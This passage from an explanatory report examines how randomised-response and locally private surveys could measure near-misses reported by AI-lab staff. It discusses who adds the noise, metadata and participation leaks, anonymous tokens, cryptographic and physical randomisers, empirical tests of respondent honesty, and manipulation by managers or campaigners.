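Partial pooling moves each lab's estimate towards the average, and moves noisier estimates further. If the labs' true rates vary with a standard deviation of τ, and each estimate has a standard error of s, the collector keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of each lab's distance from the average. With τ = 2 points and 1,000 staff at ε = 1, that fraction is 30%, so a lab with a raw estimate of 10%, in an industry that averages 4%, would get an adjusted estimate of 5.8%. For a team of 100 the fraction is only 4%, so its adjusted estimate would be close to the average. The collector also has to choose τ. Five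 labs are too few to estimate it well from the survey itself, so the choice would be largely a judgement about how much the labs' true rates differ.

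## Who adds the noise and what else can identify a respondent

The accuracy figures above assume that every answer passes through a randomiser with exactly the published probabilities. Whoever runs the randomiser may see the true answer or be able to skip the noise. Even a perfect randomiser hides only the answer and leaves other information exposed, such as whether and when someone replied.

### Three places to add the noise

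Staff can add the noise themselves by tossing coins, an app on their own phone can add it for them, or a survey body can collect the true answers and add it afterwards.

| Who adds the noise | Who can see the true answer | Who can check the noise | Local privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent, with coins or dice | Only the respondent | The respondent, but the collector can't tell whether they obeyed the coins | Yes, if people obey the coins |
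| Software on the respondent's device | The respondent and anyone who controls the device | Anyone who can read the code and confirm that the device runs it | Yes, if the collector controls neither the device nor the code |
| The survey body | The survey body, including any interviewer | Only the survey body | No |

In the Bangladeshi harassment trial, interviewers heard the answers by phone before the survey body added the noise. This is not local privacy, because the interviewer knows each worker's real answer. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a follow-up, includes a script in which the interviewer promises workers who say "yes" that "aside from me, no one will ever be able to know". An employer who obtained the file would see only noisy answers, but the worker has to trust the interviewer and the survey system.

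In return, the survey body can fix the exact number of switches, which people tossing their own coins can't do. At the invented lab, it could pick 200 people in advance and record "yes" for all of them, whatever they say. By a formula in Boudreau and colleagues, this cuts the standard error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

Fixing the number of switches also weakens the protection. If a team of ten always has two automatic "yes" answers, a third "yes" in the file proves that someone on the team reported something. Anyone who finds the list of pre-selected people can remove the noise, because a "yes" from someone not on it must be real. Boudreau and colleagues say independent switching may be better where leaks are a serious concern, as they would be at an AI lab.

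*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) adds noise even later. It trusts an auditor with the true reports and randomises which organisation the auditor audits next, because a visible audit can expose the person who prompted it. This limits what employers can infer about people from the auditor's actions, but the auditor still holds every report.

### Why coins can stop protecting people

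Respondents who flip their own coins control the noise, so nobody else ever learns their true answers. Chassang and Zehnder argue that this control is also the method's weakness, even though it makes coins seem the safest choice. The two coins and the invented lab illustrate their argument.

About 240 of the 960 people who saw nothing will get coin flips that require them to say "yes". Nobody else sees the flips, so they can say "no" without being caught. If a manager saw the file, a "yes" would raise the manager's suspicion that they saw something from 4% to 11%, while a "no" would lower it to about 1%. Someone who cares mainly about their own safety will therefore say "no".

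Everyone else with the same coins can reason in the same way. As they stop obeying, the false "yes" answers disappear and the true ones stand out. If the 40 witnesses go on following the coins, the file changes like this:

| Share of false "yes" instructions obeyed | False "yes" | True "yes" | Chance that a "yes" comes from a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 30 | 11% |
| 50% | 120 | 30 | 20% |
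| 25% | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 10% | 24 | 30 | 56% |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 100% |

In the last row, a "yes" means what it would mean under direct questioning. Witnesses who foresee this have the same reason to stay silent as before, so they say "no" too. A manager could speed up this shift by telling the team always to answer "no". The coins make no difference because each person still chooses which word to send and the manager still sees only that word. This is what Chassang and Zehnder mean when they call randomised response strategically equivalent to direct questioning.

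Hard garbling doesn't unravel in this way. If everyone says "no", the system still records about a fifth of the answers as "yes". Suppose a share a of the staff say "yes" and the system switches a "no" with probability s. The chance that a recorded "yes" is real is then

1 / (1 + s(1 − a)/a).

With s = 20%, the chance that a recorded "yes" came from someone who answered "yes" is the 17% given earlier if 4% of staff report a near-miss, but only 0.5% if one person in 1,000 does. The first person to speak up therefore has the most protection. Boudreau and colleagues add that witnesses also have less reason to stay silent, since a "no" still has a 20% chance of being recorded as a "yes".

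Chassang and Zehnder tested their theory on 720 undergraduates in Switzerland in 2015 (*Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, 2024). They ran 36 laboratory sessions, six for each version of the experiment. Each student attended one 90-minute session. Students interacted anonymously and earned an average of about 37 Swiss francs. The first wave of sessions ran from March to May. The second, in October and November, let participants learn from other people's experience.

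As the theory predicted, hard garbling got more truthful information out of people than direct questioning did. But randomised response also worked better than predicted, and some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the measured effects. In the 2019 version of their paper, Chassang and Zehnder explain these departures with a standard model of players who don't reason perfectly. In the second wave, behaviour converged on the theory's predictions, and they concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use.

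Another laboratory study, *Eliciting private information with noise*, is more favourable to randomised response. It analyses the method as a game and finds that it can have truthful equilibria, in which nobody gains by ceasing to tell the truth. In its experiment, randomised response made people more truthful, even when the truth made others think worse of them. But the game also has many other equilibria, so the rules alone don't guarantee that people will settle on a truthful one.

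Lab staff have more to lose than a student who risks a few francs by ignoring the coins. They also resemble the participants who could learn from others, because they talk to each other and would take the same survey every quarter. Coins might therefore work well in the first survey and less well in later ones. Boudreau and colleagues prefer hard garbling for continuous monitoring, but accept that coins may be better for a one-off survey by an organisation that respondents have no reason to trust.

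### Automatic noise on a personal device

An app can combine the advantages of both methods. The staff member enters a true answer, the phone randomises it, and only the result leaves the phone. If everyone at the lab entered "no", an app with the two-coin probabilities would still record "yes" for about a quarter of staff. A recorded "yes" would multiply a manager's odds that the person had entered "yes" by only 3, whatever the other staff did. The theory's objection to coins doesn't apply as long as staff can't override the app.

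Respondents can override the noise if the app shows them the randomized answer before sending it. Someone who saw no near-miss but gets a "yes" could close the app or try again until a "no" comes up. Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa warn of this in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* and require that the respondent not learn the outcome until the collector has it. A near-miss app should therefore hide the result and send the same stored answer on any second attempt.

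Lab staff could also bypass the app. Many of them could write a short script that always sends "no". Publishing the app's code would make this easier, but it also lets staff check that the noise is real. Preventing cheating therefore conflicts with letting staff check the noise, unless the collector can verify that each answer passed through the randomiser, which requires the cryptography described below. Without it, the survey relies on most people not bothering to cheat. That is more plausible with an app than with coins, because bypassing the app takes work and an honest user never sees an unwelcome "yes".

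Published code helps only if the phone runs that code. A web page is a weak way to deliver it, because the collector's server sends the program again at each visit and could send one employee a version without noise. An installed app is better if outsiders can compile the published code and confirm that the result is identical to the app. The phone must also generate the random numbers, and the app must never transmit them, because a collector who knew or could predict them could undo every change the noise made to the answers.

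### What ε does not cover

The privacy level ε doesn't cover a copy of the true answer made before the noise is added, or other signals that depend on that answer.

An employer-managed laptop is the most serious problem. Software with administrator rights can capture the screen or log keystrokes, so the employer could read the true answer before the randomiser runs. If the employer is also the collector, this would make the survey no more private than direct questioning, however small ε is. Staff should answer on a device that the employer doesn't manage. Tossing coins in private and entering only the randomised answer would also keep the true answer off the laptop, but the survey would again rely on staff to follow the coin-toss rules.

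A network address can link a record to a person even if the form doesn't ask for a name. Local differential privacy is designed to protect the person's answer even then, but the address does more harm when the survey relies on anonymity as well as noise, or when the employer can see from the office network who opened the form.

The time a respondent takes can reveal their true answer. Suppose that 80% of witnesses spend more than a minute on the form, because they have to decide whether their event counts, but only 20% of other staff do. A slow reply then multiplies the odds that the respondent is a witness by 4, while a recorded "yes" with the two coins multiplies them by 3. Together they multiply the odds by 12, which raises a 4% probability to 33%. A follow-up question that appears only after a true "yes" adds a page to the form, which reveals the answer almost with certainty.

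The app can prevent most of this by showing everyone the same screens, sending messages of the same length, and holding every answer until a fixed hour after the survey closes. It should not record how long anyone took. *Vision* (Blanchard and Gabasova, 2018) describes a design for workplace surveys that also limits the organisers' power. The server never stores even pseudonymised information, so nobody can later use it to work out who took part.

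Taking part in the survey can also suggest that someone is a witness. Suppose all 40 witnesses answer, but only a tenth of the other staff, 96 people, do. A manager who knows only who took part can then estimate that each respondent has a 40 in 136, or 29%, chance of being a witness. A recorded "yes" under the two coins would raise this to 56%, compared with 11% if everyone had answered.

The best remedy is for everyone to answer, including people who have never seen a near-miss. A lab could set aside ten minutes of an all-staff meeting for the survey and have people answer on their own phones, using mobile data. Senior managers should answer as well. The lab shouldn't publish response rates for small teams, because a missing response on a team of five is easy to notice.

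### Proving employment without giving a name

A survey that doesn't ask for names still has to keep outsiders out and stop staff from responding twice. One-time tokens can do both. In the simplest version, someone prints 1,000 random codes, seals them in identical envelopes, and lets each employee draw one. The collector accepts each code once and can tell that it belongs to an employee, but not which one, provided nobody recorded who drew what.

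A blind signature does the same job electronically. The employee's phone creates a random number and disguises it mathematically. The employer checks that the employee is on the staff list and signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. When the phone submits the signed number with the employee's answer, the collector can verify the signature, but neither the collector nor the employer can match the number to a name.

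The employer could still identify a suspect's answer by using a special signing key for that person. Staff can detect this if the lab publishes a single key and their phones check every signature against it. The employer could also sign extra numbers and submit false answers, so an outside body should issue the tokens and compare how many it issues with the headcount. Everyone should collect a token well before the survey opens, because if people collect one only when they have something to report, the request identifies them.

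A single "yes" or "no" without a team or shift reveals little about who sent it. Randomising it still makes sense, because an error in the token system or a carelessly kept server log could later restore the link to a name. Separating answers from names can also reduce the noise the survey needs, as a later section describes.

### A real survey of frontier-lab staff

In 2026, the nonprofit AIWI, which works on protections for AI employees, surveyed staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover which workplace concerns staff are aware of, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people can use. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. Although the survey doesn't count near-misses,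 it also has to get frightened people to answer.

AIWI promises not to track network addresses, use cookies or collect metadata. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and the survey stores any contact details separately from the answers. AIWI advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and offers a code they can scan to move from a work computer to a phone. It says it will not rank companies, so nobody gains by making an employer look good.

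Respondents have to take much of their privacy on trust, because their true answers go to a server run with LimeSurvey, an outside survey tool. Encryption protects the answers in transit, but whoever controls the server can read them. A combination of true answers might also identify someone, especially at a company with a small safety team.

To screen out outsiders, AIWI controls recruitment and asks about trivial details that only an insider would know. It also removes self-contradictory responses and monitors "metadata on survey completion" and unusual navigation between pages. This seems to conflict with its promise to collect no metadata. AIWI may mean only that it collects no identifying metadata, but a cautious employee can't check this. The insider questions can also reveal which company someone works for, even if they skip the question about their employer.

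Local differential privacy would let AIWI add one sensitive question, such as whether the person saw a near-miss last quarter, without ever holding a reliable answer from any individual. It wouldn't suit the rest of the survey, because randomising dozens of answers would either use up the privacy budget or add too much noise for the results to be useful. The check for contradictory responses would also stop working, because random changes create contradictions. With 300 respondents and ε = 1, the estimate from even the single added question would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

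Tokens would be a cleaner way to keep outsiders out, but issuing them requires a list of employees. Without the company's cooperation, an outside body could email a code to the work address of anyone who asks for one, but the company's mail system would then show who had asked. The outside body could avoid this by sending a code to every work address it can find, whether or not the person wants to take part.

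### Making the noise checkable

A survey has to guard against collectors who try to learn the true answer and respondents who try to avoid the noise. Cryptographic randomised response, the method of Ambainis and colleagues, prevents both. To match the odds of the two coins, the respondent's device prepares four locked values, three with the true answer and one with its opposite. The collector opens one at random, without revealing to the device which one, and learns nothing about the other three. The device also proves that the mix is three to one without revealing the answer.

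The collector therefore gets the true answer with a probability of exactly three in four, and a respondent can't stop the process after seeing an unwelcome result. The privacy would hold even against more powerful future computers, which matters for an answer that could damage a career decades later. Ambainis and colleagues also describe a more efficient version in which respondents can stop early. A collector could start with that version and switch to the full one if too many people did so.

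Staff would still have to trust the software that carries out these steps. In *Polling with Physical Envelopes*, Moran and Naor avoid computers by using sealed envelopes or scratch-off cards, which show whether someone has opened them. Their methods can be used by post. One version, which has the same probabilities as the two coins, stops a dishonest collector from learning more than an honest one would. A respondent can cheat by stopping early, but the collector catches a known share of the cheats and can estimate how many there are.

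Their other version stops respondents from distorting the result. A dishonest collector can learn the true answer, but the respondent will discover the cheating. This version keeps the true answer only two times in three, so ε falls to 0.7 and the standard error for 1,000 staff rises from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points. Moran and Naor found no practical paper method that fully prevents both kinds of cheating. Where staff fear the collector, the version that protects them from the collector is better.

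*Plinko* (Alexander, Reardon and Goldberg, 2009) describes a device that prevents both, a board of pegs like the one in the television game show *The Price Is Right*. The respondent marks one chip and drops it into a slot for "yes" or "no", and it bounces off the pegs into one of two locked boxes. The respondent can also drop unmarked chips, to test the board first and to hide the real answer from anyone watching. A chip that hits only two pegs lands in the box that matches its slot 75% of the time, as with the two coins. The demonstration board had seven rows of pegs, left 77% of answers unchanged, and cost less than 100 Canadian dollars.

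Alexander and colleagues rule out computers as a protection against a dishonest collector, because the collector can easily mislead a layperson about what a program does. Many lab staff understand programs, and some would read the code, but they might find it harder to verify the phone it runs on. The board works only in person, so it would suit a single office better than a company with remote staff.

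### Making a leak costly

A collector could also post a bond that it would lose to anyone who can prove that private answers have leaked, as in *Data Collection with Self-Enforcing Privacy* (Golle, McSherry and Mironov, 2008). In that scheme, the collector picks a secret number of 160 binary digits and publishes each digit in encrypted form. Most respondents send their own encrypted answers, but some send bait, a disguised copy of one of the encrypted digits. The senders don't know the digit's value, and the collector can't tell the bait from a real answer.

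If the collector decrypts everything and leaks the file, the bait reveals digits of the secret. Anyone who recovers the whole secret can claim the bond, and nobody can fake the evidence without breaking the encryption. But in one worked example, where a tenth of the submissions are bait and the leaked answers are right three times in four, recovering the secret takes 12,800 leaked answers, far more than a lab of 1,000 people could supply.

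A version based on randomised response suits a lab better. Each respondent's device picks at random one of the collector's encrypted digits, which it can't read. A 1 reverses the answer and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A quarter of the digits are 1s, which gives the same probabilities as the two coins. The device also proves that it followed the procedure. Every answer serves as bait, because respondents know their true answers and can work out the digit from an accurate leak of their own record.

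The list would need 320 digits, half of them from the secret. About 220 accurately leaked records should reveal half the secret number, and a computer search could find the rest. The collector would also need to be careful about what it published, because even an exact total could help someone claim the bond. Golle and colleagues give a variant that lets the collector release totals with a little noise added.

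The bond deters a collector from selling or publishing the file. It does little to stop the collector from privately disclosing one employee's record to a manager, since a single record reveals at most one digit and the employee may never learn of the leak. In that case, only the noise in the record limits what the manager can conclude.

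## Whether staff answer truthfully and what false answers do to the estimate

A survey will give the wrong rate if people answer falsely, even if the randomiser is sound and the collector is honest. Witnesses may still hide what they saw, and people who saw nothing may refuse to report a "yes" that the randomiser produces. The correction formula assumes that neither happens. Researchers have tested this assumption in factories, in online games and among voters, with conflicting results.

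### Harassment in Bangladeshi factories

The closest thing to a test on lab staff is a survey trial on harassment in Bangladesh. Boudreau and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone from two plants of a clothing maker with more than 25,000 employees. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

The trial randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three features of the survey. Some workers answered directly, while others answered under hard garbling at the 20% switching rate. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, either briefly or at length. Some didn't ask which team the worker was on or who supervised it. Workers in the comparison group answered directly, had no extra chat, and were asked about their team and supervisor.

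| Harassment in the past year | Comparison group | Rise due to hard garbling | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases in physical and sexual harassment look large because the starting rates were so low. The comparison group had about 400 workers, so 1.5% is roughly six people. In percentage points, the increase is similar for all three kinds of harassment.

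The size of the effect is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. The 2023 paper's standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 2 to 7 points for the rise in physical harassment reports. Its analysis plan had specified a different type of standard error, which widens the interval to between 0.7 and 8 points. Boudreau and colleagues used that type in slides from December 2024. They justify the narrower interval by arguing that the system switched a fixed number of answers in each batch, so some of the noise cancels out. In the slides, they call the results promising but in need of more testing.

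Neither chatting nor dropping the team questions had a clear effect. Chatting may have helped with women and put men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. This suggests that leaving out team labels would protect a lab's staff but may not persuade them to answer.

Boudreau and colleagues checked whether confusion could explain the result, because the workers averaged under seven years of schooling. Before the harassment questions, interviewers asked those in the garbling groups two true-or-false questions about how the system worked, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. Even with all of these workers' answers counted as "no", the rises were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. Interviewers also asked everyone, without garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbling groups were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests the explanation of garbling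 hadn't simply made them more open in general.

The trial couldn't fully separate the effect of garbling from the effect of the reassurance that came with it, because only the garbling script told workers that the system made it safe to report. It also couldn't check whether the extra "yes" answers were true. The analysis assumes that nobody falsely accused a supervisor. An indirect test of this assumption focused on workers with at least eight years of schooling, who are more likely to become supervisors and might gain from discrediting a rival. The effect of garbling was not consistently larger among them.

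One interviewer understood the procedure for recording garbled answers but didn't follow it, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews. Software on a respondent's phone would avoid this problem.

### What carries over to an AI lab

In the trial, more employees said "yes" about their own workplace when a system added the noise and interviewers explained it. This gives some support to automatic noise, and it is more encouraging for an app that randomises answers than for coins, because the app works in a similar way.

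The effect could be weaker at a lab. An institute at a Bangladeshi university collected the data outside working hours, whereas a developer surveying its own staff would not be independent. Reporting harassment also carries a stigma that reporting a near-miss may not. Without that stigma, fewer people would hide a near-miss when asked directly, so there would be fewer hidden cases for the added noise to recover. However, the witness may have caused the near-miss, in which case answering "yes" comes close to admitting fault.

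Hard garbling also never changes a "yes", whereas symmetric randomised response at ε = 1 changes 27% of "yes" answers to "no". The collector corrects for this in the total, but someone who found it hard to say "yes" may feel that the survey discarded their answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this discourages people.

Boudreau and colleagues also asked the trial's harassment questions only once. In the slides, they warn that over a longer period managers might retaliate more harshly to make up for the anonymity, and workers might start to accuse managers who had done nothing. A rise or fall in reports would then be hard to interpret. A lab that surveys its staff every quarter would face the same difficulty.

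Even a large gain in honesty may not make up for the noise. Across all the groups, 1.9% of workers reported physical harassment under direct questioning and 5.7% under hard garbling. If direct questions at the invented lab also drew only a third of the reports, they would give a rate of about 1.3% instead of 4%, an error of 2.7 points. A locally private survey at ε = 1 has a typical error of 3 points even if everyone is honest, so it would be no closer to the truth. At ε = 2, its error would be about half that of the direct survey. The noise also protects witnesses, whom direct questions would leave exposed.

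Boudreau and colleagues have planned a larger trial that could show whether the noise itself matters. It would survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories that supply an international clothing buyer. About a third would answer directly, a third with 20% garbling and a third with only 1%, and all three groups would get assurances of confidentiality that were as similar as possible. At the invented lab, a recorded "yes" would be genuine 17% of the time with 20% garbling and 81% of the time with 1%. If workers report just as readily at 1%, the amount of protection can't be what persuades them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that people may instead value any deniability at all, particularly if whoever sees a leaked file won't know the garbling rate.

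The plan mentions that a community survey and a pilot had already reproduced the main effect, but gives no effect sizes. Interviews were due to run from late December 2025 to February 2026. Boudreau and colleagues registered the trial publicly but do not appear to have published results. If the 1% version works as well, a lab might be tempted to choose a large ε and rely on the reassurance. Staff who did the arithmetic would then find that the survey had protected them much less than they thought.

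### Tests against known behaviour

Most studies of randomised response compare it with direct questioning and treat the higher figure as the more accurate. This "more is better" rule makes sense if the only false answers are denials. It fails if a confusing procedure leads innocent people to incriminate themselves, because that also raises the figure.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) avoided the problem by creating a misdeed they could measure. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed 6,152 of them. Each person could win $2 in a dice game by claiming a lucky roll. In one version, players privately predicted the roll and then said whether they had been right. The researchers could not identify individual cheats, but honest players should win only one time in six, so the surplus of winners implied that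 about 25% had cheated. In the other version, players had to roll a six on a digital die that recorded the result, and about 5% cheated.

The survey then asked players whether they had reported the result honestly, using one of four methods. One was direct questioning. In the forced-response method, which has the same design as the two coins, a hidden instruction told the player to answer truthfully, tick "yes" or tick "no". In the unrelated-question method, chance decided whether the player answered the sensitive question or a harmless one. The crosswise model shows two statements, one sensitive and one about something like a parent's birthday, and the respondent says only whether their answers to the two are the same or different.

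In the prediction game, 10% of cheats admitted it when asked directly, compared with 9% under forced response and 15% under the unrelated question. Neither difference was statistically significant. The crosswise model detected 28% of cheats but also misclassified about 11% of honest players as cheats. In the recorded game, where a lie might be found out, about 70% of cheats confessed under direct questioning, and no other method beat that. The crosswise model again misclassified about 12% of honest players. Forced response gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating, evidently because some players refused to admit to something they hadn't done when the instructions told them to.

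The crosswise model's estimate for the prediction game was just over 15%, much nearer the true 25% than the other methods' estimates, which were all below 5%. But the individual records showed that much of that 15% came from honest players, which the estimate alone would not have revealed. The same error rates would make the estimate badly wrong at a lab, where few people have anything to report. If 28% of the 40 witnesses and 10.7% of the other 960 staff were counted as "yes", the estimate would be 11.4%, and about nine-tenths of it would come from staff who had witnessed nothing.

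*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on why people don't follow the method's instructions. Randomised response often produced lower estimates than direct questioning, and in several experiments the estimates were negative. Respondents worried that others would take an innocent "yes" for a confession. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the question presented it as desirable, and a simple change to the method that eased the worry also helped.

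A lab could therefore take the easy precaution of wording the question so that it treats spotting a near-miss as good work. If managers really do treat it that way, staff should be less reluctant to give a "yes" that the randomization requires. The wording would have to stay neutral enough not to encourage staff to count trivial glitches, since those "yes" answers would also raise the estimate.

Non-compliance also occurs outside the laboratory. Boudreau and colleagues cite Chuang, Dupas and two co-authors, who devised tests of whether respondents follow the instructions. They found large failures in both randomised response and list experiments, where people say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. Respondents tended to pick the least sensitive answer whatever the procedure required. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that the usual correction is then invalid, because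 nobody knows how many chance "yes" answers the data contain.

The best result for randomised response comes from a test against an actual vote. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had found only 44% against it. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro sampled 2,655 people from 19 counties who had voted, according to public records, and compared their answers with the official count. Direct questions understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties. Randomised response came much closer, and in the best case its error was a tenth as large. More people declined to answer under randomised response than under the other indirect methods, but fewer than under direct questioning.

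It is unclear why the method worked on Mississippi voters and failed on dice players. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that a practice round matters, and that people cope better when chance picks the answer than when it picks the question. Conditions were also easier than they would be at a lab. No employer was reading the voters' answers, and the typical county in the sample voted 64% against the amendment, so a few careless answers could hardly distort the result. The same number of careless answers could easily distort an estimate of a 4% rate.

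*More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) summarises an older meta-analysis whose results fall between these. In six studies with a known true rate, estimates from randomised response came substantially closer to that rate than those from direct questioning, but still fell short. Together, these results show that randomised response can make people more honest, but may not. A lab that relied on coins would be assuming that its staff would answer more like the Mississippi voters than the dice players.

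### The dispute over the crosswise model

The crosswise model seems to solve the problem of refusal, because neither "same" nor "different" is an obviously safe answer and nobody has to say "yes" to something they didn't do. If the harmless statement is true for a quarter of people, the probabilities are the same as with the two coins, so ε is again about 1.1.

Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies with about 71,000 participants. On average, the crosswise model gave higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questioning, and the gap was larger for more sensitive behaviour. But 39 of the studies assumed that higher estimates were more accurate, and only one, by Höglinger and Jann, checked the answers against what each person had done.

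The rival explanation is that some people don't understand the question, or can't be bothered with it, and pick an answer at random. If a share r of respondents do so, the estimate becomes

(1 − r) × true rate + r/2,

which is closer to 50% than the truth. For any behaviour that fewer than half of people engage in, random picking therefore looks like extra honesty. The false accusations in the dice games would require between 21% and 24% of honest players to have picked at random. That is a lot, but in other studies cited by Meisters and colleagues, between 2% and 19% of respondents admitted having done so.

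Random picking would also produce the pattern that Sagoe and colleagues found with sensitivity, so their finding does not rule it out. They measured the sensitivity of a behaviour by how far the direct estimate was from 50%. Random picking has no effect at 50% and its largest effect far from 50%.

Meisters and colleagues used a framework proposed by Walzenbach and Hinz to separate the two explanations. They studied desirable and undesirable behaviours, both common and rare. The informative cases are bad behaviours that most people engage in and good ones that few do. If the crosswise model makes people answer honestly, it should raise the estimate for a common bad behaviour, while random picking should lower it towards 50%. The results mostly favoured honesty. Random picking couldn't explain the model's advantage, though a small amount was still possible, especially for common bad behaviours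 and when the harmless statement added a lot of noise.

Even a small amount of random answering is too much for a near-miss survey. If the true rate is 4%, the estimate rises to 6.3% when 5% of staff pick at random, and to 8.6% when 10% do. Meisters and colleagues may well be right about why crosswise estimates are usually higher, but the crosswise model could still double a lab's estimated near-miss rate. Detailed instructions and comprehension checks may help at a lab, since they can reduce false accusations among highly educated people, according to earlier work they cite.

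Using employees' own birthdays to add noise also creates a problem at work, because the employer has their dates of birth on file and could undo the noise. A parent's birthday is harder to find, but it never changes. If the survey uses the same one every quarter, a change in someone's answer proves that their true answer changed, as with the two stored answers described earlier. Each survey would therefore need a new harmless statement that the employer can't look up.

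### How much each false answer costs

The damage from disobedience is easy to calculate. With Y recorded "yes" answers from n staff, the correction formula given earlier puts the number of witnesses at

(Y − nq) / (p − q).

The formula expects each person who saw nothing to add q to Y on average. Someone who refuses to send a chance "yes" adds nothing, so the estimated number falls by

q / (p − q) = 1 / (e^ε − 1).

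At ε = 1 this is 0.58 of a witness. Someone who saw nothing and deliberately sends "yes" adds 1 to Y instead of q, which raises the estimate by

(1 − q) / (p − q) = e^ε / (e^ε − 1),

or 1.58 witnesses. The other cases follow in the same way:

| What the person does | ε = 1 | Two coins | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing, always sends "no" | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Saw nothing, always sends "yes" | +1.58 | +1.50 | +1.16 | +1.05 |
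| Saw a near-miss, always sends "no" | −1.58 | −1.50 | −1.16 | −1.05 |
| Saw nothing, picks at random | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Refusal does the most harm because so many people can refuse. If 10% of the 960 staff who saw nothing always send "no" at ε = 1, the estimate falls by 56 witnesses, or 5.6 percentage points. The average estimate is then −1.6%, and about seven surveys in ten give a negative rate. Under direct questioning, the estimate would fall by only 4 points even if every witness lied. The error in the randomised survey exceeds 4 points once about 7% of those who saw nothing refuse at ε = 1, or about 27% at ε = 2.

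A larger survey does not reduce the bias. In the lab of 1,000, with 10% refusing, the usual 95% interval would miss the true rate about 45% of the time. In a company of 5,300 with the same behaviour, it would miss 99% of the time because the interval is narrower.

The collector might not notice the refusals. If 10% of staff refuse, the lab should expect about 262 recorded "yes" answers, compared with 269 if everyone obeyed and nobody had seen anything. That shortfall could pass for chance, since the count would be low enough to rule out every possible number of witnesses only about 7% of the time.

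Different kinds of false answer can also cancel out. If 96 people who saw nothing refuse to send "yes" and another 112 who saw nothing pick at random, the average estimate is exactly 4%, even though a fifth of the staff ignored the procedure. A believable result is therefore poor evidence that people followed the rules. Similarly, the crosswise model came closest to the truth in the prediction game partly because it counted honest players as cheaters.

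These figures apply when people control what they send, as they do with coins. If an app adds the noise and staff can't bypass it, nobody can refuse to send a random "yes". A witness who enters "no" then lowers the estimate by exactly 1, and someone who falsely enters "yes" raises it by exactly 1, as under direct questioning. Hard garbling has the same property. This is probably the strongest statistical reason to let software add the noise. Chassang and Zehnder also argue that coins stop protecting people once enough people disobey them.

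### Managers and campaigners

Some people may want to move the estimate. A manager might prefer a low rate, and employees who want the company to slow down might prefer a high one. If they randomize their answers with coins, or with an app they can bypass, they can shift the estimate more than they could under direct questioning.

Suppose a manager persuades a team of 50, two of whom saw a near-miss, to send "no" regardless of their coin flips. At ε = 1, this lowers the estimate by 31 witnesses, taking the lab's estimated rate from 4% to 0.9%. If 25 campaigners who saw nothing all sent "yes", they could double the rate to 8%, compared with 6.5% under direct questioning. The collector can't discard their answers as outliers, because a dishonest "yes" looks the same as any other.

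Albert Cheu, Adam Smith and Jonathan Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2021) that this weakness extends beyond randomised response to every method in which each person sends a single message without seeing anyone else's. With any such method, m people out of n who send whatever they like can shift an estimated rate by an amount on the order of m/(εn) when ε is small. This happens because the privacy guarantee forces an honest person's message to depend only slightly on the truth. The collector therefore has to magnify small differences in the data, which also magnifies the effect of the attackers' messages.

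Stronger privacy therefore lets each attacker distort the estimate more. A lab that split a yearly ε of 1 evenly across four quarterly surveys would use ε = 0.25 in each, and one dishonest "yes" would count as 4.5 witnesses.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman also found that methods with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, and that long lists of answers make attacks more powerful. For example, with the five-answer list from earlier and ε = 1, an attacker can add about 3.3 people to one kind of near-miss under k-ary randomised response. Under optimised unary encoding, an attacker who sends a row of five 1s can add about 3.2 people to each of the four kinds at once. An honest device would produce such a row only about once in 400 reports, so a collector might notice a few dozen of them, but attackers could send rows with two or three 1s instead. This is another reason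 to prefer the k-ary method for a short list.

The natural defence is to make people prove that their answer went through the randomiser. The cryptographic version of randomised response described earlier does this, so an attacker at ε = 1 counts as 1 witness instead of 1.58. The proof doesn't show that the person entered the truth, however, so 40 campaigners could still double the rate by entering "yes". The defence also requires one-time tokens or something similar, because an attacker who can answer five times has five times the influence.

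Recording each respondent's team would expose a manager who told everyone to say "no". Even if nobody on a team of 50 had seen a near-miss, the chance that randomization at ε = 1 would leave all 50 recorded answers as "no" is about one in six million. But team labels also help to expose witnesses, and a manager who knew about the check could evade it by telling only half the team to say "no". A rule against giving staff instructions about the survey, with an outside body to receive complaints, would probably do more good with fewer drawbacks.

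### Questions with a known answer

A collector can look for disobedience by asking questions whose true answers it already knows. In the planned trial in Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues intend to ask workers whether an accident has killed anyone at their factory, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports. If garbling leads to more "yes" answers than direct questioning does, some of the "yes" answers must be false.

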